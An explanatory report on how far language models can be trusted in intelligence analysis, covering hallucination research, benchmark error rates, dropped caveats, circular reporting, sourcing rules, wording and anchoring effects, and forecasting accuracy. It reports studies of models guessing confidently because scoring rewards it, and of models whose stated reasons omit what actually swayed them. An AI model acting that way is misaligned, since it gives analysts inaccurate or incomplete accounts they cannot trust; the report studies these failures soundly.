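In May 2025 researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce what is now the best-known explanation of confabulation. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

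Their argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They compare writing a true statement with an easier job, sorting a half-and-half mix of true and false statements. They prove that, for a model fresh from this stage:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − two correction terms

The correction terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match its training text overall. Birthdays meet the first condition, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model can't infer it from the name, so it can do no better than a coin toss at sorting right dates from wrong ones. A 50 per cent error rate in sorting implies an error rate near 100 per cent when the model writes a birthday, unless it declines to answer.

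The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text sets a rough minimum for the rate of these errors. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The share seen once is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because it appears many times, but a deputy commander's name or the date a battalion moved is likely to appear rarely, as a birthday is.

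Later training partly teaches models to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is 30 per cent sure of an answer scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If the test deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 75 per cent sure. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by these scores, so they may discard a version that makes fewer false statements.

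Scoring models by accuracy alone can make a more careful model look worse. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, their scores imply that this method cut wrong answers from about 28 per cent of questions to 9 per cent, but also cut right answers from 71 per cent to 61 per cent.

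A developer has an interest in blaming the tests, but other work supports the point about incentives. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. The training used questions with checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to estimative judgments. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters' preference for confident answers can also encourage models to invent facts.

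Researchers disagree about whether confabulation is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that confabulation is avoidable because models can abstain when they are uncertain. Both can be right, since the proof does not rule out abstaining. An agency has to decide how many unanswered questions it will accept in exchange for fewer false answers.

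### How often models get facts wrong

Published error rates measure different things, and their names can mislead. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4 per cent. Of the questions it failed to get right, it answered 4 per cent wrongly and the rest partially or not at all, so the figure is not the share of all its answers that were wrong.

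The model that answers the most questions correctly can be riskier to use than one that answers fewer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most right, 68 per cent, but its net score of 46 (roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) implies that it got about 22 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's scores imply that it got about 59 per cent right and only 5 per cent wrong. An analyst looking for leads to check might reasonably choose Claude Fable 5.1, but Gemini 4 Carbon would be a better choice for text that goes straight into a brief.

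These figures are a large improvement. In November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones on an earlier version of the test, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best net score was 13. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 even after Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

Models differ most on questions that have no true answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The models made up an answer 33.6 per cent of the time overall, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for the small model GPT-5-nano to 92 per cent for another small model. An agency could run the same test with invented army units before buying a model.

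Tests of summaries measure whether a model stays faithful to a document it is given. Vectara, a software company, has models summarise articles from a collection it does not publish, so that developers cannot train on them. It then uses software to look for statements that the article does not support. Vectara's own paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), cautions that automatic checkers still struggle to identify such statements accurately, so small differences between models' scores may mean little. A summary that omits a warning may also pass, because the article supports everything left in it.

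The reliability of a chatbot's citations depends heavily on the subject. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions a test in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6 per cent of its references on scientific topics with a broad, established consensus. News is less settled and closer to intelligence work. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers that four consumer chatbots gave to news questions in 2025. They found serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent of the answers, including missing citations and citations that did not support the claim. The chatbot versions tested are now more than a year old.

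### Five errors from one cable

Suppose a cable says, "A source with indirect access said that the brigade had not received the new missiles by 3 March." A model could misreport this in several ways, and retrieval-augmented generation helps with some of these errors much more than others.

| Error | What the draft states | What retrieval changes |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | "A 5 March embassy cable reports that the missiles have arrived", though no such cable exists | Helps a lot, because software can reject a reference that matches no document |
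| Real source, unsupported claim | "The brigade is training on the missiles", with a citation to the real cable | Helps only if someone compares the claim with the cable |
| Dropped caveat | "The brigade had not received the missiles by 3 March", with nothing about the source's indirect access | Does little, because the model already had the caveat |
| Denial turned into an assertion | "The brigade had received the missiles by 3 March" | Does little, for the same reason |
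| Background knowledge slipped in | "The brigade, based near the northern border, had not received the missiles", though the cable gives no location | Reduces the need for such additions but does not prevent them |

Readers of ordinary summaries often welcome accurate background added by a language model, but in intelligence it can do harm. For example, a model summarizing a cable might add a brigade's location from an old news article. An analyst who thinks the location came from the cable may count it as fresh evidence that the brigade is still there.

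The dropped caveat is probably the hardest of the five to notice, because the remaining words do appear in the cable. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that fluent text can contain distortions that conventional accuracy checks miss. Here, without the caveat, the sentence seems to support a stronger conclusion than the cable does.

Even with retrieval, ordinary scoring rewards a model for guessing when a search finds no clear answer, as Kalai and colleagues point out. *HalluHard*, a test that uses long conversations and checks answers against full documents, remains difficult for leading models even when they can search the web. On some tasks they make more errors later in the conversation, apparently because they build on earlier mistakes.

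The best evidence on overstated conclusions comes from summaries of scientific research. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated the findings more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three of them did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. A typical overstatement turns "the treatment helped patients in this trial" into "the treatment helps patients". In intelligence, the same error would turn "three deserters from one battalion complained of hunger" into "troops are going hungry". Better search would not have prevented these overstatements, because the models already had the right text.

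### One error in forty claims

A low error rate for each claim can still produce many faulty briefs. Suppose a model drafts a brief with 40 factual claims and has a 1 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent, so the brief has a 33 per cent chance of at least one error. If the error rate is 5 per cent per claim, that chance rises to 87 per cent. To bring the chance of a faulty brief below 5 per cent, the model would have to get fewer than about one claim in 780 wrong.

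Real errors probably cluster, because a model that misreads one cable may get several claims wrong at once. If errors always came in fours, the average would still be 0.4 per brief, but a tenth of the briefs would contain four errors each and the rest would contain none.

### One report that looks like two

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a factory is making attack drones, which is odds of 1 to 4. A report then arrives that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The report multiplies the odds by four, making them even, or 50 per cent. A second report of the same quality from an independent source multiplies the odds by four again, making them 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

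A model can easily make the second case look like the first:

1. An agent reports that the factory is making drones, and a model summarises the report for a shared database.
2. An embassy rewords the summary for its weekly cable, and a military staff puts it in a briefing. Neither mentions the agent's report.
3. An analyst's search tool later finds the cable and the briefing, which have different dates, wording and letterheads.
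4. The model writes, "Two reports indicate that the factory is making drones."

The analyst counts the same evidence twice, multiplying the odds by four each time, and arrives at 80 per cent when the evidence supports only 50. On the ICD 203 scale, this raises the judgment from "roughly even chance" to "likely", bordering on "very likely". US analysts made much the same mistake with Curveball without a model's help, but a model can reword the same evidence differently for every office that asks.

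The result is worse if the first summary was wrong. Suppose the agent had actually denied that the factory was making drones, and that such a denial is four times as likely if the factory is not making them as if it is. The odds should have fallen to 1 to 16, or about 6 per cent. The embassy and the military staff would both have copied the model's mistake, and the analyst would still have reached 80 per cent.

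### What the sourcing rules require

American agencies already have rules against losing track of a claim's origin. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the 2015 directive known as ICD 206, tells analysts to:

- add an endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific judgment depends on one;
- cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form;
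- take the description of an intelligence source's quality from the source document, and explain any substantial change to it;
- preserve short-lived sources, such as the transcript of a chat session, for at least a year.

ICD 206 also strongly encourages, but does not require, a statement about the sources as a whole, including which of them meaningfully corroborate one another. If the embassy and the military staff had followed these rules, both would have cited the agent's report, and the analyst would have seen the same reference twice. But the rules cover only the types of finished analysis that agencies put on a central list, which may not include a weekly cable or a staff briefing. In a crisis, an agency may issue an assessment without full sourcing and add the sourcing within 30 days.

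ICD 206 does not mention AI. The Washington Times (2024) reported in March that an ODNI and CIA strategy called for new tradecraft to deal with the dangers of generative AI, including false information. On 2 December that year, ODNI issued a standard, ICS 206-01. Federal News Network reported that it is unclassified, replaces a non-public standard from 2017 and covers the citation of generative AI.

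Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT* says the standard treats AI tools as sources, so analysts must give readers enough detail to judge what a tool contributed and how far to trust it. Zubic's practitioner guide, *ICS 206–01*, says these details include the tool's name, model version and relevant settings, the origin of the training data, and performance measures. Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser, told GovCIO Media & Research that the guidance lets analysts cite a machine's inferences and "how they were determined".

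ICS 206-01 also covers information that a provider did not create. According to Pangea Research, the citation should then identify who created it and what the provider changed. If applied to model summaries, this rule would show that the two drone reports share an origin. But the standard applies to public and commercial information and the intelligence made from it. A model's summary of secret cables seems to fall under ICD 206 alone, which has no instructions for citing a model.

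### What a citation to a model can show

When an endnote names the model, version and prompt, readers know that a model was involved and can discount the passage if that version later proves faulty. Someone can also rerun the prompt if the agency has kept the same version and documents.

A human source who reports that a brigade has certain missiles may have seen them, but a model has only processed text in which somebody else described them. A performance score measures the model's average reliability, so it does not show whether the missile claim is the one wrong claim among 40. Analysts may also be unable to say where the model's training data came from if the developer keeps the data secret.

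To verify the claim, a reader needs a citation to the passage in the cable, with a note that a model found or summarised it. If the claim came from the model's training, there is no passage to cite, and the analyst should either find a document that supports it or leave it out.

### People misquote too

Human writers also make these errors, as the drafters of the Iraq assessments did when they dropped their caveats. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas pooled 46 studies of how medical journal articles quote other research. About 17 per cent of the quotations misrepresented the work they cited, and about half of those errors were serious. Experts wrote the articles, which had usually been through peer review.

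This figure and the 31 per cent for news chatbots come from studies that counted different errors in different material, so they don't show that people are twice as accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee directly compared science summaries by people and by models, and found that the odds of a summary containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher for the models. Their comparison covers one kind of error and models from early 2025 or before, and no agency has published a similar one for intelligence reports.

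A model's mistakes could be harder to discover than an analyst's, even if both make them equally often. Two analysts who misremember a cable will probably misremember it differently, and their disagreement may lead someone to reread it. But if two offices use the same model, they may get the same mistake, so there would be no disagreement to prompt a check.

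## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

Rewording a question can change a language model's answer, even when the analyst reveals no preference and gives the model accurate reports. Wording also affects people's answers, and psychologists have measured the size of this effect for half a century.

### What wording does to people

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved no one. Most people took the certain option. When the researchers described the same outcomes as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, most people chose the gamble.

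Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that an irrelevant number can pull an estimate towards it, an effect they called anchoring. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed about 25 per cent, and those who saw 65 guessed about 45 per cent.

Experience in intelligence work does not seem to reduce the effect of wording. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, Reyna and colleagues (2014) gave intelligence agents, students and other adults 30 choices like the disease problem. The agents reacted more strongly to gain or loss wording than the students did, and were more confident in their decisions. The researchers think this is because experienced people rely more on the overall meaning of a situation, and "some will live" means something different from "some will die". These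 were choices between gambles, so the study does not show how much wording changes an officer's estimate of a foreign government's plans.

### Gains, losses and negations

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models similar choices about a disease, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Every model chose the certain option less often when the text described losses. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

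Giving the models more background does not reliably reduce the gap. When the researchers let them read up to four short notes about the options before choosing, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the notes counted against the gamble, so some of GPT-4.1's improvement may only reflect a push towards the safe choice.

All six models answered without first working through the problem. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and found that gain or loss wording barely affected reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, but affected conversational models more than it affected the people. The difference between the two kinds of model seems to come mainly from training in mathematical reasoning.

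That result may not extend to questions with nothing to calculate. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims. One version of a question might give a 60 per cent chance of success, and another a 40 per cent chance of not succeeding. The models' advice (yes, no or uncertain) changed in 32 per cent of cases, but flipped between yes and no in only 0.6 per cent. The most common change was from uncertain when the question described success to no when it described failure.

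Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the stable models in Ge and colleagues' tests with gambles, but its advice changed in 33 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' cases, and in 14 per cent in a smaller test with more conversational wording. Arithmetic can settle a gamble with stated payoffs, but not a decision about a career. Estimating a foreign leader's intentions is closer to the career decision, and a shift from "we cannot tell" to "no" would matter a great deal in a warning.

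Wording also affects how models check other people's text, which is one of the jobs the CIA plans to give its AI "co-workers". In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge 3,300 items for truthfulness, toxicity, grammar or whether they helped with a prohibited task. They asked about each item twice, for example whether a comment was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent model must say yes to one question and no to the other.

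GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers on 5.7 per cent of items on average, and GPT-5 on 5.8 per cent. The smallest Llama model did so on 66 per cent, more than the 50 per cent expected from random answers. Llama models tended to answer yes however the question was worded, while OpenAI's tended to answer no. If an agency had a model check drafts against ICD 203, the number that passed could depend on whether the question on the checklist was "Does this draft address contrary evidence?" or "Does this draft neglect contrary evidence?"

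### A number that means nothing

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether seeing an earlier score changes the score a model gives. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts out of 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1, but did not clearly change for two Llama models.

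The random score may not explain the whole effect, because the prompt also included an attempt number. In a closer look at two models, including these details mattered much more than whether the score was high or low. The models also could not have detected that the score was random, and a genuine earlier score would be some evidence of quality. The same ambiguity arises when an analyst pastes last month's estimate into a prompt. The estimate may deserve some weight, but the model could give it weight even if it was based on no evidence.

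Wording seems to change a model's answer much more when the model knows little about the subject. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) measured how strongly an anchor, a number mentioned in the prompt, affects the answers of the open model gpt-oss-120B. Its index is 0 when the model ignores the anchor and 1 when it repeats it. The median was 0 for general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities. An anchor may be a reasonable guess when there is nothing else to go on. But the number of missiles in a hidden depot is, to a model, much like an invented quantity, so a stray figure in the prompt could supply most of the answer.

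### The order of the reports

Solomon Asch showed in 1946 that people form a better impression of someone when a list of traits begins with the favourable ones. Order also affects language models, but the direction varies. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 gave more weight to earlier items, and that this effect was about five times as large in some conditions as in others. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found the opposite in Llama and Qwen models, which relied more on whichever source came just before the question.

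In *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026), researchers swapped the positions of a correct text and a conflicting one. The effect ranged from 11 percentage points in one direction to 56 in the other across six combinations of model and test, so an analyst cannot correct for order with a simple rule such as putting the best report last.

Somebody always chooses the order of the reports in a prompt, even if it is only the engineer who decided that a search tool should list the closest matches first. A report's position is not evidence, so shuffling dated reports should not change the estimate. The dates are evidence because a newer report may supersede an older one.

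### A premise inside the question

The question "Why is Country A preparing to attack?" assumes that an attack is being prepared, which the reports may not show. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested the effect of such assumptions with about 13,000 claims, most of them either true or false. They phrased each claim in five ways, from a neutral request to check it to a demand for a report confirming it.

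With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly rejected 84 per cent of false claims when the question was neutral, 76 per cent when it called the claim widely accepted, and 59 per cent when the user demanded the report. The demand also reveals what the user wants, so the drop from 84 to 76 per cent better measures the effect of calling a claim widely accepted. The same wording raised accuracy on true claims from 80 to 86 per cent, so it made the model agree more often whether or not the claim was true.

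Some claims in the collection, like most claims that matter in a crisis, were neither clearly true nor clearly false. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a suitably neutral answer to only about 4 per cent of these, averaged over the five wordings.

If a colleague asks why Country A is preparing to attack, an analyst may reasonably suppose that the colleague has seen a report of preparations. A careful analyst would still ask to see it, or at least mention that the available reports do not establish any preparations. If a model goes straight to Country A's motives, the reader may assume that somebody has checked that the preparations are real.

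Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *FramingQA*, built candidate answers and premises into questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics. The nine open models they tested often had good average accuracy, but almost never answered every version of a question correctly. That is a strict test, because each yes-or-no problem came in at least 54 versions. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right only about 6 per cent of the time. The more useful warning is that a model with good average accuracy can still reliably fail on a particular wording.

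### Separating wording from chance

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. An analyst who asks two versions of a question once each and gets different answers cannot tell whether the wording or chance caused the difference.

Asking each version of a question many times helps separate the effect of wording from chance. When Zhang and colleagues did this with three models, two answers to the same wording disagreed 7 per cent of the time, even with the temperature at zero. Answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed 34 per cent of the time, a difference too large for chance alone to explain.

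A simple formula in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) shows why repeating one wording is not enough:

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

P is the probability that the model answers yes, θ is the model's leaning toward yes or no, and m is the effect of the wording, which is added in one version of the question and subtracted in the other. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A smaller s moves P closer to 0 or 1.

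With invented values of θ = 0.5 and m = 1, the model answers yes 82 per cent of the time to one version of the question and 38 per cent to the other if s is 1. If s is 0.2, the figures are 99.9 and 8 per cent. An analyst who repeated only the first wording would then see almost perfect agreement and never learn that the other wording nearly always produces the opposite answer.

The model's explanation is also unlikely to reveal that the wording affected its answer. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labelling a text as written by an expert rather than as of unknown origin shifted models' choices by up to 18 percentage points, but their stated reasons almost never mentioned the label.

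### One question in four versions

Suppose an analyst has six dated reports about troops near a border. The table gives four ways to ask about them.

| Version | Question | What a stable analyst would keep constant |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "How likely is Country A to attack Country B within 30 days?" | This answer is the reference point |
| Opposite outcome | "How likely is it that Country A will not attack Country B within 30 days?" | This probability and the plain one add up to 100 per cent |
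| Irrelevant number | "This is item 85 in the file. How likely is Country A to attack Country B within 30 days?" | The probability is the same as in the plain version |
| Built-in premise | "Why is Country A preparing to attack Country B, and how likely is it to do so within 30 days?" | The probability is the same, and the answer says whether the reports show any preparations |

In every version, a stable analyst would also give the same level of confidence and rely on the same reports. To run the test on a model, the analyst would:

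1. Keep the reports, the model version, the settings and the definition of an attack the same throughout.
2. Ask each version 50 times, in a new conversation each time, with the reports oldest first in half of the runs and newest first in the other half.
3. Subtract the answers to the opposite version from 100, so that all four measure the chance of an attack.
4. Compare the spread of answers within each version and order with the gaps between their averages.

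If answers to one version typically vary by about 6 points, and each version is run 50 times, chance will rarely put the two averages more than about 2.4 points apart (twice 6 × √(2/50)). A bigger gap suggests that the wording changed the answers. But with enough runs, even a trivial gap will be larger than chance would explain, so the analyst should decide beforehand how large a gap matters. Chandramouli and Gernand chose 10 points. On the ICD 203 scale, a shift from 50 to 60 per cent changes "roughly even chance" to "likely".

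### The list that comes before the answer

The explanations a model lists can also shape an estimate before anyone asks for a probability. Suppose an analyst asks for possible explanations of the build-up, and the model lists a full invasion, a limited raid, a blockade and an exercise. Someone who starts by giving each explanation equal weight would put the chance of hostile action at 75 per cent before reading any reports. If the model had listed only "an attack" and "an exercise", the same person would have started at 50 per cent.

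Few analysts would weigh a list so mechanically, and none of the experiments described here measured the effect on analysts. But a list also affects how analysts read the reports, just as having "exercise" as a ready explanation affected how Israeli analysts read theirs in 1973. An analyst who later tests the four versions above may find that they agree perfectly, because the model's list has already determined what counts as an explanation.

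### Asking fifty ways

Defenders of these tools can point out that an agency could measure a model's sensitivity to wording every week, for very little money, by asking it the same question in fifty wordings. Each wording can go in a new conversation, so earlier answers don't influence later ones. The agency could hardly do the same with its staff, who remember their first answer and try to be consistent with it.

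Asking a model the same question repeatedly is more useful when the wording varies. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, the gap between gain and loss wording changed by up to 50 points from one paraphrase to another, so testing only four wordings may miss one that skews the answer. If wording affects the answers more than chance does, asking fifty wordings four times each will show more about a model's typical answer than asking four wordings fifty times each.

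Sometimes a single change to the prompt removes most of the effect of wording. When Zhang and colleagues stated the probabilities of both success and failure, disagreement between versions of the question fell from 34 to 7 per cent, about the level expected by chance. Telling the models to look past the wording reduced it only to 23 per cent. But stating both probabilities requires knowing them, and an analyst asking whether a country will attack does not.

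A model's answers to fifty wordings of a question also shouldn't be counted as fifty separate opinions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that repeated answers from a model add little when its errors are correlated. If all fifty prompts include the same mistranslated cable, the answers may agree closely and all be wrong. Agreement across wordings rules out only the wording as a source of error, and averaging the answers cannot recover a hypothesis that none of the prompts allowed for.

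## Can a model judge how likely something is?

A model can give the same answer to fifty wordings of a question and still be wrong. To find out whether its probabilities are reliable, analysts have to record them and then compare them with what happens.

### Scoring a probability

A single event rarely shows whether a probability was right. If an analyst puts the chance of a coup at 70 per cent and no coup comes, the analyst may have judged badly, or the estimate may have been sound and the less likely outcome happened. The difference becomes visible over many forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so a well-calibrated analyst's 70 per cent forecasts come true about seven times in ten.

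The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean of the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose an analyst gives ten events a 70 per cent chance each, and seven of them happen. The squared error is 0.3², or 0.09, for each of the seven and 0.7², or 0.49, for each of the other three, so the average is 0.21. If the analyst had said 95 per cent every time, the squared errors would have been 0.0025 and 0.9025, and the average would have been 0.2725, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent.

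A useful forecaster needs both calibration and discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If four in ten border crises end in fighting, a forecaster who says 40 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which crises are more likely to end in fighting. The Brier score rewards both skills.

### How well people do

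The psychologist Philip Tetlock made measuring the accuracy of political forecasts a serious subject. In his 2005 study of political experts, the experts tended to be overconfident, and even the best did worse than statistical models. He then helped run the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments with volunteers. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers more than 150,000 of the volunteers' forecasts about 199 events. Skill was surprisingly consistent over time, and people did better if they were open-minded, knew politics, had training in probability or worked in teams. The most accurate became known as superforecasters.

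Intelligence agencies rarely keep such records, but one Canadian unit did. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa, to which 15 analysts had attached numbers in internal drafts. The Brier score was 0.074, and 94 per cent of the forecasts fell on the right side of 50 per cent. The analysts were too cautious, especially on hard and important questions.

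That is a very good record, though the study left out forecasts too vague to score. When Mandel and Barnes counted those without numbers as 50 per cent, the score worsened only to 0.097. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for the idea that the analysts did well because they had picked easy subjects.

Security officials answering by instinct do far worse. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected about 63,000 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at defence colleges. Statements they called 90 per cent likely to be true were true 58 per cent of the time. The Canadian analysts were experts on their own regions, and managers and colleagues had questioned their forecasts. Review may therefore explain much of the difference between the studies. American analysts' records are smaller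 and more mixed. Friedman describes one set of 99 forecasts as poorly calibrated overall.

### Where models stand in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on public questions that resolve within months. The most recent evidence comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily explain.

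| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals (0 is a tie) |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Individually, people still had an edge in the summer, when four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

Results on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, are similar. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, led by one from the company Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Less than a year earlier, the best model had trailed them by 0.017 Brier points, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which projected parity for November 2026.

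Models overtook the general public sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the median public forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. GPT-4.5 was still the best model at the time. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

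The winning entries are more elaborate than a chatbot. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and has another model examine the reasoning. In spring 2026 Metaculus entered 65 simpler bots of its own, all with the same prompt. Metaculus reports that only one reached the top 20 and none reached the top ten. An analyst who types a question into a general assistant is using something closer to these simpler bots than to the winning systems.

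### Leaked answers and borrowed prices

A model can look like a good forecaster because it has already seen the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that some papers that report models beating superforecasters used questions whose outcomes were already known. Researchers try to choose events that happened after the model's training text ends, but they may have the wrong end date, and a search tool can return an article written after the event. Live tournaments avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet.

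They do not prevent a model from borrowing someone else's forecast. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the prompt includes the current price or crowd forecast. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in finding fault.)

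In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) then measured what the entrants added to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the large number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and they had seen the price too. Dominus also compared ForecastBench's own plain models with and without the price, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always saying 50 per cent earns 50. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by copying the price.

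So the claim of parity is strongest for whole systems that have access to other people's forecasts. The Metaculus result is the more convincing of the two because Metaculus hid its professionals' predictions from the bots, although a bot could still look up a betting market elsewhere.

ForecastBench's human scores date from a single round in July 2024, so the organisers use statistical adjustments to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

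Luck has an especially large effect on small forecasting contests. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a clearly worse forecaster wins a 50-question tournament 24 per cent of the time. In November 2026, superforecasters beat the betting site Polymarket on 16 US Senate races, scoring 0.086 to Polymarket's 0.101 (lower is better). One race was still undecided, and Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the opposite result there would raise the superforecasters' score to 0.108, a change larger than their lead over Polymarket.

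### How close are these questions to an agency's?

Tournament organisers need questions that will soon have clear answers. Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and ForecastBench included a question on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. ForecastBench also draws some questions from ACLED, a database of political violence, and these are closer to intelligence work. But forecasters can do well on many tournament questions by finding the right data series and extending it, and an intelligence agency often has no such series.

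The events that matter most to an agency are rare, and average scores barely reflect skill at predicting them. Suppose an agency watches 100 borders for a year and attacks come across two of them. A forecaster who gives every border a 2 per cent chance of attack scores 0.0196. Another gives 20 per cent to ten borders, including the two that are attacked, and zero to the rest, and scores 0.016. A government would much prefer the second forecast, but its score is better by less than 0.004. That difference would go unnoticed in a test that also included hundreds of questions on share prices and football.

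Forecasts that are well calibrated overall can still be biased on important questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million crowd forecasts, which generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Much of the evidence an agency uses is secret, so a model may have no market price to use and little news to search. The plain models' 51.5 shows how poorly models can forecast without a price, though a system that could search the agency's own reports would probably do better. No published test has compared a model's forecasts with those of analysts who read the same secret reports. The Canadian analysts' Brier score of 0.074 is not a substitute for such a test, because Brier scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are.

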